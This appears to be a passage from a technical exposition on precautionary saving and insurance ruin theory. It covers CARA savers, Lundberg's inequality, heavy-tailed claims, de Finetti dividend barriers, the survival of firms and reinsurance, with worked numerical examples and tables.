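Growth in the middle row can be extremely slow. The agent saves most of the surplus from good years and draws on it in bad ones, so its wealth moves almost at random, except that it cannot fall below zero. Its typical size grows with the square root of time. If temporary shocks move yearly income by about 20 percent, a rough calculation gives savings of about two years' income after a century and roughly three times that after 1,000 years. An exact balance between patience and returns is also unlikely in practice. When returns vary from year to year, the condition depends on the average logarithm of Rβ instead of Rβ, and consumption grows without limit if this average is above zero.

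### Why a CARA saver has no target

Under some utility functions, an impatient agent may have no wealth target. Chamberlain and Wilson mention an example by Schechtman and Vera Escudero in which consumption grows without limit even though Rβ is below 1. This can happen with CARA preferences because the agent's prudence does not fall as its wealth grows.

Caballero (1990), in *Consumption Puzzles and Precautionary Savings*, solves the many-period problem for such an agent. When the discount rate equals the interest rate, the agent consumes a fixed amount less each year than its savings and expected income could sustain forever. It invests the difference, so its consumption rises by a constant amount each year on average. If the yearly shocks to consumption are normally distributed with standard deviation s, this average rise is αs²/2, where α is absolute risk aversion.

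Suppose, for example, that a worker earns $100,000 and faces lasting shocks with a standard deviation of $10,000 a year. The interest rate and her discount rate are both 4 percent, and α is 0.03 per thousand dollars. Her consumption rises by $1,500 a year on average. To pay for this, she saves $37,500 every year, whether she owns nothing or a billion dollars. Using estimates of actual income risk and a relative risk aversion of 3, Caballero calculates that precaution could explain consumption growth of about 2 percent a year in the United States.

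Impatience reduces a CARA agent's saving by a fixed amount too. Wang, in *Caballero Meets Bewley* (2003), splits this saving into three parts: a response to temporarily high or low income, a constant addition for precaution and a constant subtraction for impatience. None of these depends on wealth, so whichever of precaution and impatience is stronger at the start stays stronger. If the worker in the example discounts at 6 percent instead of 4, she still saves about $21,600 a year on average, and never stops. If she discounts at more than about 8.8 percent, impatience outweighs precaution and her debt keeps growing. A CRRA saver's precautionary motive, by contrast, weakens as her wealth grows, until impatience offsets it.

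The CARA saver also has no wealth target when the two motives exactly cancel. In Wang's model economy, the interest rate adjusts until the motives cancel for everyone. People then save when their income is above its long-run average and draw on savings when it is below, but their wealth does not tend to return to any particular level after a run of good or bad luck.

Caballero chose CARA because he could solve its equations exactly, even though it allows negative consumption. Carroll and Toche consider CARA with only income risk an unrepresentative special case. When the return on savings is also risky, a CARA agent's consumption no longer rises linearly with its wealth, so the amount it saves depends on how rich it is.

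## The insurance ruin model: how fast the chance of ruin falls as reserves grow

In the buffer-stock models, a household holds a reserve so that it can keep consuming when its income falls. The insurer in the classical ruin model collects premiums, pays claims and keeps whatever is left, and the model is used only to find the probability that the reserve ever runs out. Because the model ignores consumption and discounting, actuaries can calculate how much each addition to the reserve lowers that probability.

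### A steady income and random claims

The insurer starts with a reserve u and receives premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random moments, λ of them a year on average, and each has a random size with mean μ. At time t the reserve is

U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t))

where N(t) is the number of claims so far and the X's are their sizes. This is the Cramér–Lundberg model. It assumes that claims arrive independently of one another and that all their sizes are independent draws from the same distribution. Ruin happens if U(t) falls below zero, and ψ(u) is again the chance that this ever happens.

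Premium income is c = (1 + θ)λμ, where the safety loading θ is the fraction by which premiums exceed expected claims. Money is measured here in units of the average claim, so μ is 1. With θ at 0.2, an insurer that expects 100 claims a year collects premiums worth 120 average claims, and its reserve grows by 20 a year on average.

If premiums do not exceed expected claims, ruin is certain whatever the reserve. Denisov, Gotthardt and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic approach to risk processes with level-dependent premium rate*, use the term "net-profit condition" for the requirement that premiums exceed expected claims. When premiums are lower than expected claims, the insurer loses money on average and eventually uses up any reserve. When the two are equal, the reserve has no tendency to rise or fall, but its random swings get larger over time, and a run of bad luck eventually exhausts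 it.

This can take a very long time. If claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, the typical gap between premiums and claims after n claims is about √(2n) times the average claim. The typical gap would reach a reserve of 1,000 average claims only after about 500,000 claims, or 5,000 years at 100 claims a year.

With a positive margin, the reserve tends to grow, and an insurer that survives its early years is much safer later. *Ruin Probability-Based Initial Capital of the Discrete-Time Surplus Process* (Sattayatham, Sangaroon and Klongdee, 2013) calculates the smallest starting reserve that keeps the chance of ruin at or below a chosen level, in a version of the model with exactly one claim per period. To keep that chance at or below 10 percent with a 10 percent margin, the insurer needs 4.3 average claims to cover 10 periods, 9.8 to cover 100, and 12.0 to cover either 1,000 or 10,000.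 With a 25 percent margin, the requirement levels off at about 5 average claims.

### Lundberg's inequality

For most claim distributions, ψ(u) has no simple formula, but it does have a simple upper bound. Denisov and colleagues prove this in a few lines. The proof is easy to follow if we give each reserve level U a score, e^(−rU), which is 1 when the reserve is empty, below 1 when the insurer has money, and above 1 when it has been ruined.

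How the average score changes from one claim to the next depends on r. If r is very small, the average score falls, because the reserve grows on average. If r is large, it rises, because an occasional big claim raises the score enormously. In between is one value at which the average score stays the same. This value is the adjustment coefficient, R (unrelated to the interest factor in the saving models), and it solves

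E[e^(R(X − cT))] = 1

where X is the size of a claim and T is the time since the previous one.

The score starts at e^(−Ru) and is never negative. Since its average stays at e^(−Ru), the chance that it ever exceeds 1 can be no larger than that. (Similarly, if people hold $1 on average and nobody is in debt, at most one in a hundred can hold $100.) Ruin would push the score above 1, so

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

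This is Lundberg's inequality. The lecture notes *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance* (Chen, 2024) describe each extra unit of reserve as multiplying the chance of ruin by e^(−R). So if one extra unit removes 15 percent of the risk, the next removes 15 percent of what is left.

R is larger when the margin is larger and when claims vary less. Chen shows that R is always below 2θμ/E[X²], a bound that shrinks as very large claims become more common. With a 20 percent margin, R is about 0.35 if every claim is the same size and 0.17 if claim sizes are exponential with the same average, so the insurer with identical claims needs roughly half the reserve for the same protection.

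### The price of safety with exponential claims

With exponential claims of mean 1, the chance that a claim exceeds x is e^(−x). Claims above 5 are rare, and claims above 20 practically never happen. In this case an exact formula exists:

ψ(u) = e^(−θu/(1+θ)) / (1 + θ)

The formula does not include λ, the number of claims a year. If an insurer doubles its business with the same margin on each policy and the same reserve, its gains and losses come twice as fast, but its chance of eventual ruin stays the same.

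With θ at 0.2, R is 1/6. An insurer that starts with nothing has an 83 percent chance of ruin, since an early claim will probably arrive before it has collected enough premiums. It needs a reserve of about 26.5 average claims to bring the chance down to 1 percent, and about 40.4 to bring it down to 0.1 percent. Each further tenfold cut costs another 13.8. (Lundberg's inequality alone would have suggested 27.6 for the 1 percent level, so it is a close guide here.)

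The table gives the reserve needed, in average claims, for different margins.

| Margin (θ) | 10% chance of ruin | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.3 | 95.7 | 144.0 |
| 10% | 24.3 | 49.6 | 74.9 |
| 20% | 12.7 | 26.5 | 40.4 |
| 40% | 6.9 | 14.9 | 23.0 |

Doubling the margin from 20 to 40 percent lowers the reserve needed for a 1 percent chance of ruin from 26.5 to 14.9, so a higher margin can substitute for a larger reserve. An insurer that keeps its reserve at 40.4 and doubles its margin cuts its chance of ruin by a factor of about 140, to 0.0007 percent.

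In this model, each further tenfold cut in the chance of ruin requires no more additional reserves than the last. But the absolute reduction from adding a fixed amount shrinks quickly as reserves grow. Adding the amount of one average claim to an empty reserve lowers the chance of ruin by almost 13 percentage points, while adding the same amount to a reserve of 26.5 average claims lowers it by only 0.15 points.

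### When one claim can outweigh all the others

Lundberg's inequality does not hold for every kind of claim. *A Lundberg-type inequality for an inhomogeneous renewal risk model* (Andrulytė, Bernackaitė and colleagues, 2015) gives two conditions for it: premiums must exceed expected claims, and the average of e^(hX) must be finite for some positive h. The second condition fails for heavy-tailed claims, where the chance of a very large claim falls more slowly than any exponential function. These claims have no adjustment coefficient, and *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) notes that the classical theory does not apply to them.

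Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin*, dealt with this case. For a broad class of heavy-tailed claims and a large reserve, the chance of ruin is approximately

ψ(u) ≈ (1/θμ) × ∫ P(X > x) dx, taken from x = u to infinity

Suppose the chance that a claim exceeds x is (1 + x)^(−2). The average claim is still 1, and half of all claims are below 0.42. But about one claim in 440 exceeds 20, compared with one in 485 million under the exponential distribution. With a 20 percent margin, the approximation becomes 5/(1 + u). A 1 percent chance of ruin then requires a reserve of about 499 average claims, and a 0.1 percent chance about 4,999. Each tenfold cut in risk multiplies the reserve by about ten, whereas with exponential claims it adds only 13.8 average claims.

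The formula follows from the fact that ruin usually comes from a single very large claim. *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem* (Zachary, 2014) gives a short proof based on this principle of "one big jump". After n ordinary claims, the reserve has typically grown to about u + 0.2n. The chance that the next claim is larger than that, and so causes ruin, is (1 + u + 0.2n)^(−2). Adding up these chances over all future claims gives about 5/(1 + u).

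With exponential claims, ruin from a large reserve usually comes from a long bad run. At a 20 percent margin, claims in the typical run are about 20 percent more frequent and 20 percent larger than normal, and it takes roughly 130 of them to use up a reserve of 26.5. If the reserve is larger, the run has to last longer to cause ruin, and the probabilities of each additional stretch multiply together. With heavy-tailed claims, ruin usually comes from a single huge claim, which only has to be bigger to exhaust a larger reserve. If a claim of 1,000 is a quarter as likely as one of 500, as it is in this example, doubling the reserve cannot make the insurer much safer. The reserve needed for safety therefore depends more on how the largest losses are distributed than on the average loss.

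A higher margin also helps less, because it builds up the reserve between disasters but doesn't make the disasters smaller. Raising it from 20 to 40 percent halves the approximate chance of ruin at a given reserve, so the reserve needed to keep that chance at 1 percent falls from 499 to 249.

The size of the shortfall at ruin differs too. When an insurer with exponential claims is ruined, its shortfall averages one mean claim, whatever reserve it started with. In the heavy-tailed example, an insurer that started with 499 and was ruined has about an even chance of a shortfall above 499. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) studies insurers that may survive a period below zero. According to *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (Sakuma and Tashiro, 2026), allowing such periods makes almost no difference to the chance of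 ruin for an insurer with heavy-tailed claims and a large reserve, as long as very deep shortfalls still cause ruin.

The heavy-tailed formula is accurate only for large reserves, and the reserve needed depends on the margin. In the example, a more careful calculation gives a chance of ruin closer to 1.1 percent than 1 percent at a reserve of 499. Konstantinidis (1999), in *Comparison of Ruin Probability Estimates in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, tested the approximation on somewhat less extreme claims and found much bigger errors at thin margins. With a reserve of 100 average claims and a margin of 1 percent, the approximation gives a 0.14 percent chance of ruin, but his computed bounds are 7 and 38 percent. At such a thin margin, many ordinary claims can also add up to ruin, and the formula accounts only for ruin from a single huge claim. With a 20 percent margin, the approximation was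 only about 8 percent below his lower bound.

If no claim can exceed a maximum M, an adjustment coefficient always exists, and Chen shows that it is larger than ln(1 + θ)/M. With a 20 percent margin, a reserve of about 25 times the largest possible claim therefore keeps the chance of ruin below 1 percent, however the smaller claims are distributed. This is often far more than necessary, but it gives a limit based on the size of the worst shock, which is impossible when claims have no maximum.

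Losses from causes other than earthquakes and hurricanes can also be heavy-tailed. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) mentions the lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, as a model of car insurance claims. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) suggests that losses from PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, are probably heavy-tailed, although this needs checking against reliable data.

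A reserve of 500 average claims would therefore be hoarding for the insurer with exponential claims but not for the one with heavy-tailed claims, even though both have the same average claim and margin.

### A margin that shrinks as the reserve grows

So far the insurer has earned the same margin whatever the size of its reserve. But an insurer with a large reserve may cut its prices to attract customers, or divert part of its money to other activities. Denisov and colleagues study what happens when the margin shrinks towards zero as the reserve grows. They find that the chance of ruin then falls more slowly than any exponential function, even if no claim can exceed a fixed maximum.

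Suppose claims are exponential and the margin is 3/(1 + x), where x is the current reserve in average claims. The margin is 20 percent at a reserve of 14, 3 percent at 99 and 0.3 percent at 999. For this case, a formula that Denisov and colleagues quote gives

ψ(u) = 16/(u + 4)² − 32/(u + 4)³

For large reserves, the chance of ruin falls in inverse proportion to the square of the reserve. The table compares the reserves needed in this example with those in the two earlier ones.

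| Chance of ruin | Exponential claims, constant 20% margin | Exponential claims, shrinking margin | Heavy-tailed claims, constant 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.5 | 35 | 499 |
| 0.1% | 40.4 | 121 | 4,999 |
| 0.01% | 54.2 | 395 | 49,999 |

The insurer with the shrinking margin has an advantage at first, because it earns more than 20 percent while its reserve is below 14. But each tenfold cut in its chance of ruin eventually requires about 3.2 times the reserve. At high reserves it earns so little that ordinary bad luck can greatly reduce its reserve before the margin widens again.

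The margin can also shrink so fast that ruin becomes certain, even though premiums always exceed expected claims. In the exponential example, this happens if the 3 in the margin is replaced by 1 or less. With 0.9, premiums exceed expected claims by 45 percent at a reserve of 1 and by about 8 percent at a reserve of 10, but ruin is certain from any starting reserve. The net-profit condition guarantees a chance of avoiding ruin when the margin is constant, but not when it shrinks towards zero.

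If the margin shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the reserve, the chance of ruin falls roughly as e^(−k√u), where k depends on the size of the margin and the variability of the claims. Each further tenfold cut in the chance of ruin still takes a larger addition to the reserve than the last, but the additions grow much more gradually than in the table. An agent that lets its margin shrink as it grows richer therefore gets less protection from the same reserve than one that keeps its margin constant, and the faster the margin shrinks, the more protection it loses.

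### Investment, unknown claim rates and changing risks

The classical model keeps the reserve in cash at zero interest, whereas real insurers invest it. Antipov and Kabanov (2026), in *On Integral Equations in the Ruin Theory with Risky Investments*, consider an insurer that puts its whole reserve into a risky asset with an average return a and volatility σ. If 2a is larger than σ², and very large claims are not too common, the chance of ruin falls as u^(−β) for large reserves, where

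β = 2a/σ² − 1

With an average return of 5 percent a year and volatility of 20 percent, β is 1.5, so holding ten times the reserve cuts the chance of ruin by a factor of about 32. With volatility of 35 percent, β is negative and ruin is certain. A market crash takes a share of the reserve, so a richer insurer loses more money, whereas the size of an insurance claim does not depend on the insurer's wealth.

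Investing only part of the reserve reduces this danger but does not remove it. *Exact solution of the ruin problem in the Cramér–Lundberg with proportional investments* (2026) notes that with a risky asset, the chance of ruin falls as a power of the reserve even when claims are exponential. If the insurer with 35 percent volatility kept half its reserve in cash at zero interest, β would be about 0.63. Ruin would no longer be certain, but multiplying the reserve by ten would divide the chance of ruin by only about 4.

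The model also assumes that the insurer knows how often claims will arrive. Sakuma and Tashiro replace the known claim rate with a random one that stays fixed once drawn. Suppose an insurer sets a 20 percent margin, but there is a 5 percent chance that claims will be 25 percent more frequent than it expects. In that case, its premiums would be less than its average claims and ruin would be certain. Its chance of ruin is therefore at least 5 percent, however large its reserve.

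Smaller mistakes matter too, especially when claim sizes are exponential. Suppose instead there is a 10 percent chance that claims are 10 percent more frequent than expected. At a reserve of 40.4, the overall chance of ruin is then about 0.41 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the unlikely case. This share rises towards 100 percent as the reserve grows, because the thinner margin in that case gives a smaller adjustment coefficient, so the chance of ruin falls more slowly. In the heavy-tailed example, the same uncertainty only raises the approximate chance of ruin from 5/(1 + u) to 5.6/(1 + u). The model keeps the premium fixed, although an insurer that noticed the extra claims in time could raise it.

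Risks can also change over time. Andrulytė and colleagues let each claim and each wait between claims have a different distribution. The chance of ruin still falls at least exponentially for large reserves if premiums exceed expected claims on average in the long run and both very large claims and very long waits are uniformly rare. In *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment*, the insurer moves between states with different claims, and heavy-tailed claims in one state can be enough to put the insurer in the heavy-tailed case. An insurer whose records cover only quiet years could therefore hold far too small a reserve.

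The classical model leaves out dividends, which was de Finetti's objection to it. With a constant margin, an insurer that survives accumulates profit without limit. The formulas for ψ(u) depend on this growth, because by the hundredth year most of the money protecting the insurer is retained profit.

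## Why minimising ruin gives no stopping point, and how paying out sets one

An insurer that aims only to avoid ruin has no reason to pay anything out. With exponential claims, an addition of a given size to the reserve removes the same share of the remaining risk whether the insurer holds 10 average claims or 10,000. At 10,000, the reduction is too small for any owner to care about, but the objective gives no value to dividends, so even a tiny reduction justifies keeping the money. The insurer therefore keeps all its profit, and if it survives, its surplus grows without limit. Albrecher and Thonhauser, in *Optimality Results for Dividend Problems in Insurance*, call this unrealistic, as do Avram, Palmowski and Pistorius.

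Suppose the insurer instead sets a fixed ceiling and pays out everything above it. Ruin then becomes certain in the long run. If each year carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of losses larger than the ceiling, the insurer has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years and less than a 0.01 percent chance of lasting ten million. A higher ceiling delays ruin but leaves ψ(u) at 1, so an insurer that minimises ψ(u) rejects a ceiling of 10 million average claims just as it rejects one of 10.

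This argument assumes that losses can accumulate without limit. If good years always came before losses totalled more than 50, a ceiling of 50 would be safe forever. The classical model doesn't guarantee this, because its claims are independent.

### De Finetti's alternative

De Finetti objected that real insurers pay dividends, and *Dynamic Decision Problems in an Insurance Company* also calls assuming otherwise "not very realistic". To find the policy that maximises discounted dividends before ruin, de Finetti studied a surplus that moves up or down by one unit at each step. He found that the insurer should pay nothing while its surplus is below a certain level, called a dividend barrier, and pay out everything above it.

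A dollar paid out now is worth a dollar to the owners. A dollar kept in the company helps to protect future dividends, but it protects them less as the reserve grows. There is therefore a barrier, the reserve level at which the two dollars are worth the same.

Gerber and Shiu (2004), in *Optimal Dividends*, study a surplus that rises by μ a year on average and fluctuates continuously, with a yearly standard deviation of σ. The owners discount at a rate δ. If V(x) is the value of all future dividends when the surplus is x, then below the barrier

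(σ²/2)V″ + μV′ − δV = 0

The solutions combine e^(rx) and e^(sx), where r is the positive root and s the negative root of (σ²/2)x² + μx − δ = 0. Ruin at zero means that V(0) = 0, so V(x) is proportional to e^(rx) − e^(sx). At the barrier V′ is 1, because another dollar goes straight to the owners, and at the best barrier V″ is also zero. This last condition gives r²e^(rb) = s²e^(sb), and therefore

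b* = ln(s²/r²) / (r − s)

Setting μ = 1 puts all amounts in years of average profit. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.046, s is about −0.546, and the best barrier is about 8.4. The table compares this barrier with others for an insurer that starts with a surplus of 4.

| Barrier | Value of dividends | Average years until ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.3 | 9 |
| 8.4 | 14.9 | 110 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 38,000 |
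| 40 | 3.8 | 840 million |
| None (never pays) | 0 | 86% chance of never failing |

Raising the barrier from 8.4 to 20 makes the company last about 350 times as long, but its owners lose more than a third of the value. They wait longer for the first dividend, and at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, dividends from the extra millennia add almost nothing to the value.

An insurer whose reserve starts at the best barrier is worth exactly μ/δ, which is 20 here. Gerber and Shiu, in *On Optimal Dividends*, call this formula "intriguing", because μ/δ is also the value of receiving the average profit forever, although this insurer is certain to fail. With no risk, the owners could take out the 8.4 reserve at once and still receive 1 a year forever, worth 28.4 in total. The risk costs them 8.4, which the starting reserve exactly offsets.

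It also follows that the best barrier cannot exceed μ/δ. Each dollar of surplus up to the barrier adds at least a dollar of value, so the value at the barrier is at least as large as the barrier. Raising the volatility from 2 to 4 raises the barrier from 8.4 to 14.4, and raising it to 8 gives a barrier of 18.1, but at any volatility the barrier cannot exceed μ/δ, which is 20 here.

### Patience and penalties

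More patient owners choose a higher barrier, though the effect is surprisingly weak.

| Discount rate (a year) | Best barrier | Average years until ruin, starting at the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4 | 120 |
| 0.5% | 18.1 | 17,000 |
| 0.05% | 27.6 | 2 million |

Making the owners a hundred times as patient roughly triples the reserve. The average time to ruin rises exponentially with the barrier, so a modest addition to the reserve protects dividends much further in the future. There is no best barrier only if the owners do not discount at all, because then a higher barrier always produces more total dividends.

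A separate penalty for ruin also raises the barrier. With a 5 percent discount rate, a penalty of 20, which equals the value of the business at its best barrier, raises that barrier from 8.4 to about 10 years' profit. A penalty of 20,000 raises it to about 21.7, and each further tenfold increase in the penalty adds only about 4.2. The limit of μ/δ applies only when there is no penalty. *Optimal dividend payment under time of ruin contraint* (2014) shows something similar for exponential claims. If the insurer earns an extra reward for each moment it stays in business, any high enough barrier is the best one for some size of reward. So an agent can put a very large penalty on ruin and still have a stopping point, as long as the penalty is finite and the agent discounts the future.

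The stopping point also depends on the reserve earning less than the discount rate. In these examples it earns nothing. If it earned the full 5 percent discount rate, the owners would lose nothing by waiting for dividends and would never have a reason to take out the last safe dollar. For households, the stopping point similarly depends on the balance between patience and returns.

Owners who value every dollar equally also act as if they were risk-averse while the surplus is below the barrier, since V(x) is concave there. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) let a firm choose among activities with different average earnings and risks. A profit-maximising firm is cautious only because of the threat of bankruptcy. When its surplus is near zero, it picks the activity that is best for survival. As it gets richer it takes on more risk, and at the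 barrier it picks the activity with the highest average earnings, however risky.

### Problems with a barrier

A single barrier is not always best. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) gives conditions under which it is, and mentions an example by Pablo Azcue and Nora Muler where another strategy does better. For some kinds of claims, an insurer with very little money does better to pay it all out at once, while a richer one should save up to a higher level.

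A barrier also makes dividends erratic, because the insurer pays them quickly while its surplus is at the barrier and stops after every loss. *Stable Dividends under Linear-Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that companies and investors like stable dividends. Gerber and Shiu consider an insurer that pays dividends at a limited rate whenever its surplus is above some threshold. If this rate is lower than its average profit, the insurer may survive forever.

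For example, suppose the insurer starts with a surplus of 8.4 and pays out 0.9 a year whenever its surplus is above 8.4. Its chance of ever failing is 13 percent, and its dividends are worth 14.2. Under the barrier, ruin is certain and the dividends are worth 20. If the insurer pays only 0.5 a year, the chance of ruin falls to 3 percent and the value of the dividends to 8.7. At either rate it always keeps some of its profit, so if it survives, its surplus grows without limit.

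### How fast endless accumulation has to be

An agent that wants some chance of lasting forever cannot keep a fixed ceiling on its reserves, but it could let the ceiling rise slowly and pay out anything above it. How slowly the ceiling can rise depends on how likely very large losses are.

For the fluctuating surplus above, the equivalent of the adjustment coefficient is R = 2μ/σ², which is 0.5. With a ceiling of b, the yearly chance of ruin is roughly μRe^(−Rb). If the ceiling rises as k ln t, where t is time, that chance shrinks in proportion to t^(−kR). When kR is above 1, the yearly chances add up to a finite total over all time, and the insurer may survive forever. Otherwise the total is infinite and ruin is certain. Since R is 0.5 here, k has to be above 2 for the insurer to have a chance of surviving forever.

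Suppose the ceiling after t years is 15 + 3 ln(1 + t/100). An insurer that starts with a full reserve of 15 then has about a 5 percent chance of ever failing. If the ceiling stayed at 15, it would fail after about 3,600 years on average. The rising ceiling reaches 22 after 1,000 years and 43 after a million. An insurer that paid out nothing for a million years would hold about a million years' profit.

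Heavy-tailed losses require much faster growth. If claims have a tail index of 2, the chance of a claim larger than x falls as 1/x². With a ceiling of √n after n claims, the chance that the next claim exceeds it is about 1/n. These chances add up to infinity over all future claims, so ruin is certain. A ceiling of √n × ln n grows just fast enough to avoid this, because the chances are then about 1/(n(ln n)²), which have a finite sum.

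After a million claims, this ceiling is about 13,800 times the average claim. By then an insurer with a 20 percent margin can expect to have earned about 200,000 times the average claim, so it has to keep about 7 percent of its profit. After 100 million claims, the share is below 1 percent. The ceiling has to be higher if claims have heavier tails. For a tail index a above 1, it has to rise somewhat faster than n^(1/a), where n is the number of claims. As a approaches 1, this gets close to rising in proportion to n, which would take a fixed share of all profit.

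An insurer with light-tailed losses and a reserve ceiling that rises logarithmically is hoarding in the strict sense, because there is no level at which it stops accumulating. In practice, nobody could tell it apart from an insurer with a modest buffer. But an insurer that minimises its chance of ruin would not pay out reserves above that ceiling, since every dividend makes ruin slightly more likely.

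### Keeping ruin below a tolerance

Early risk theory usually had a less extreme aim than minimising ruin. Borch's *The Rescue of an Insurance Company after Ruin* says that it studied how an insurer could reduce the probability of ruin to "an acceptable level". An insurer with this aim can stop adding to its reserves once it reaches that level.

With μ = 1 and σ = 2, an insurer that pays no dividends during the period needs a starting reserve of about 4.7 to keep its chance of ruin within one year at 0.5 percent. It needs about 9.7 for ten years and about 10.6 for an infinite horizon. The last two numbers are close because, as in the classical model, most of the risk of ruin comes early. The starting reserve for an infinite horizon is finite, but the insurer must keep accumulating afterwards to hold the chance of ruin at 0.5 percent.

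A one-year tolerance renewed each year does not require this. The insurer can begin each year with 4.7 and pay out the rest, provided its owners top up the reserve after a bad year. In exchange, it accepts eventual ruin, as a 0.5 percent risk each year leaves only about an 8 percent chance of getting through 500 years. Limiting the risk to 0.5 percent over all time is therefore a much stricter policy.

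A requirement on the final surplus can also make an insurer that minimises ruin pay dividends. In *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint*, this requirement fixes the total payout, so the insurer can choose only when to pay.

### Which firms survive

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could assume firms maximise profit, because competition would drive out those that did not. Dutta and Radner reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate around a positive average, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected discounted value of the money a firm pays out. If profit meant earnings, the best policy would be to pay out nothing, and investors would never see a return. Under their definition, a profit-maximising firm uses a barrier, and Dutta and Radner prove that it fails with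 probability 1 and that its expected lifetime is finite.

A firm that pays out less than its average earnings may survive forever. Suppose investors put 8.4 into a firm with the same average profit and volatility as before, and it pays them a constant 0.5 a year. The firm has an 88 percent chance of never failing, and at a 5 percent discount rate its payments are worth about 9.4. Investors could get 20 from a profit maximiser, but 9.4 is still more than they put in.

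Whether such a firm can raise money depends on investors' other options. Dutta and Radner assume that some firms are more productive than others. The least productive firm that gets funded must maximise profit to pay investors the market return, but a more productive firm can pay the same return and keep some money back. In one of their examples, an entrepreneur pays investors the market return but takes no pay, leaving his share in the firm as a reserve.

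New firms arrive every period. Profit maximisers keep failing, so the number alive at any time levels off, while the number of firms that never fail keeps growing. The share of profit maximisers among all firms therefore falls towards zero.

Firms that will never fail can take a very long time to outnumber profit maximisers. Suppose nine profit maximisers and one cautious firm start up every year. The profit maximisers last about 120 years on average, and each cautious firm has a 50 percent chance of lasting forever. After 1,000 years there are about 1,100 profit maximisers and 500 firms that will never fail. After 10,000 years there are still about 1,100 profit maximisers, but 5,000 firms that will never fail. If the profit maximisers discounted at 0.5 percent and lasted 17,000 years, these firms would need about 300,000 years to catch up with them.

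The result also depends on whether firms can be refinanced, taken over or copied. If a failing firm can always raise new money at a constant cost, a profit maximiser may keep doing so and never disappear. Dutta and Radner reply that this cost may rise each time until the owners give up. They also acknowledge that shareholders might take over a firm that accumulates too much capital. And if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only profit maximisers, and Friedman's argument would hold.

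This selection changes which firms remain without making any particular firm more cautious. A firm may have a large reserve because its managers fear ruin, but it would survive just as well if they kept money back out of habit or a wish to run a bigger company. Finding that most old firms are rich therefore doesn't show that most new firms accumulate, or that the old ones did so from fear. The most numerous firms also need not hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner cite a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to outnumber profit maximisers, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

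## What can replace a reserve, and what makes a large one costly

In the classical ruin model, an insurer's only protection is its reserve, and a larger reserve never harms it. Real agents can often protect themselves more cheaply in other ways. A large reserve can also keep them from pursuing other goals and attract new dangers.

### Reinsurance and smaller bets

Reinsurers insure insurers. Under proportional reinsurance, the reinsurer pays a fixed share of every claim in return for a premium. Suppose the insurer with exponential claims and a 20 percent margin passes on half of every claim, and the reinsurer charges the same margin. Each claim now costs the insurer half as much, so its adjustment coefficient doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. The reserve it needs for a 1 percent chance of ruin falls from 26.5 average claims to 13.3. If it keeps a reserve of 26.5, its chance of ruin falls to about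 0.012 percent. In exchange, it gives up half its expected profit.

If the reinsurer charges a higher margin of 30 percent, the insurer loses three-quarters of its profit, and the reserve it needs falls only to 24.8. At 40 percent, the insurer has no margin left, and ruin becomes certain.

An insurer can get the same protection without a reinsurer by halving the size of each policy. Selling half as many policies of the original size would not change its chance of eventual ruin. An agent that takes many small risks instead of a few large ones therefore needs a smaller reserve.

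Chen also describes excess-of-loss reinsurance, under which the insurer pays each claim up to a limit and the reinsurer pays the rest. This is especially useful against heavy-tailed claims. The insurer in the earlier heavy-tailed example needed a reserve of about 499 average claims. If a reinsurer covers the part of any claim above 20 and charges twice its expected payout, the insurer's expected profit falls by about a quarter. But no single claim can then cost the insurer more than 20, so Lundberg's inequality applies again and a reserve of about 80 is enough. Passing on half of every claim at an unchanged margin would halve the profit and lower the reserve only to about 250.

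For an insurer with CARA utility, the best limit is ln(1 + θ)/α, where θ is the reinsurer's loading and α is the insurer's risk aversion. With a loading of 20 percent and α at 0.01 per average claim, the limit is about 18 average claims. Wealth does not appear in the formula, so the insurer buys the same cover however rich it becomes.

### Pooling, credit and guarantees

Two insurers can also pool their reserves and claims. If each holds 13.3 and their claims are independent, each has a 9.1 percent chance of ruin on its own. The pool holds 26.5 and has a 1 percent chance. Ten such insurers in a pool would need only about 2.7 each for the same 1 percent chance. But pooling doesn't reduce the chance of ruin if the same storms always hit every member equally, because the pool's claims then grow in proportion to its reserve. Pooled insurers also fail together. On their own, the two insurers had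 a 0.8 percent chance of both failing, slightly less than the pool's 1 percent.

A credit line lets an insurer borrow when its reserve runs out and recover later. Apart from interest and fees, a line worth 10 average claims protects the insurer as well as a reserve of the same size, but the lender may refuse just when the insurer needs the money. An insurer with a reserve of 10 average claims and a credit line of 16.5 has a 1 percent chance of ruin if the lender always pays. If the lender has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance of ruin rises to about 2.5 percent.

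A guarantor, such as a parent company or a government, covers an agent's losses without requiring repayment. If the guarantor always paid, the agent could not be ruined and would need no reserve, though it would have less reason to avoid large risks. Even a guarantor with a 10 percent chance of being unable to pay reduces the reserve the insurer needs from 26.5 average claims to 12.7.

The table compares these arrangements for an insurer with exponential claims, a 20 percent margin and 100 expected claims a year. Amounts are in multiples of the average claim.

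| Arrangement | Reserve for a 1% chance of ruin | Expected yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve alone | 26.5 | 20 |
| Half of every claim passed on, 20% loading | 13.3 | 10 |
| Half of every claim passed on, 30% loading | 24.8 | 5 |
| Pool with one independent insurer | 13.3 each | 20 each |
| Credit line of 10 | 16.5 | 20, less interest and fees |
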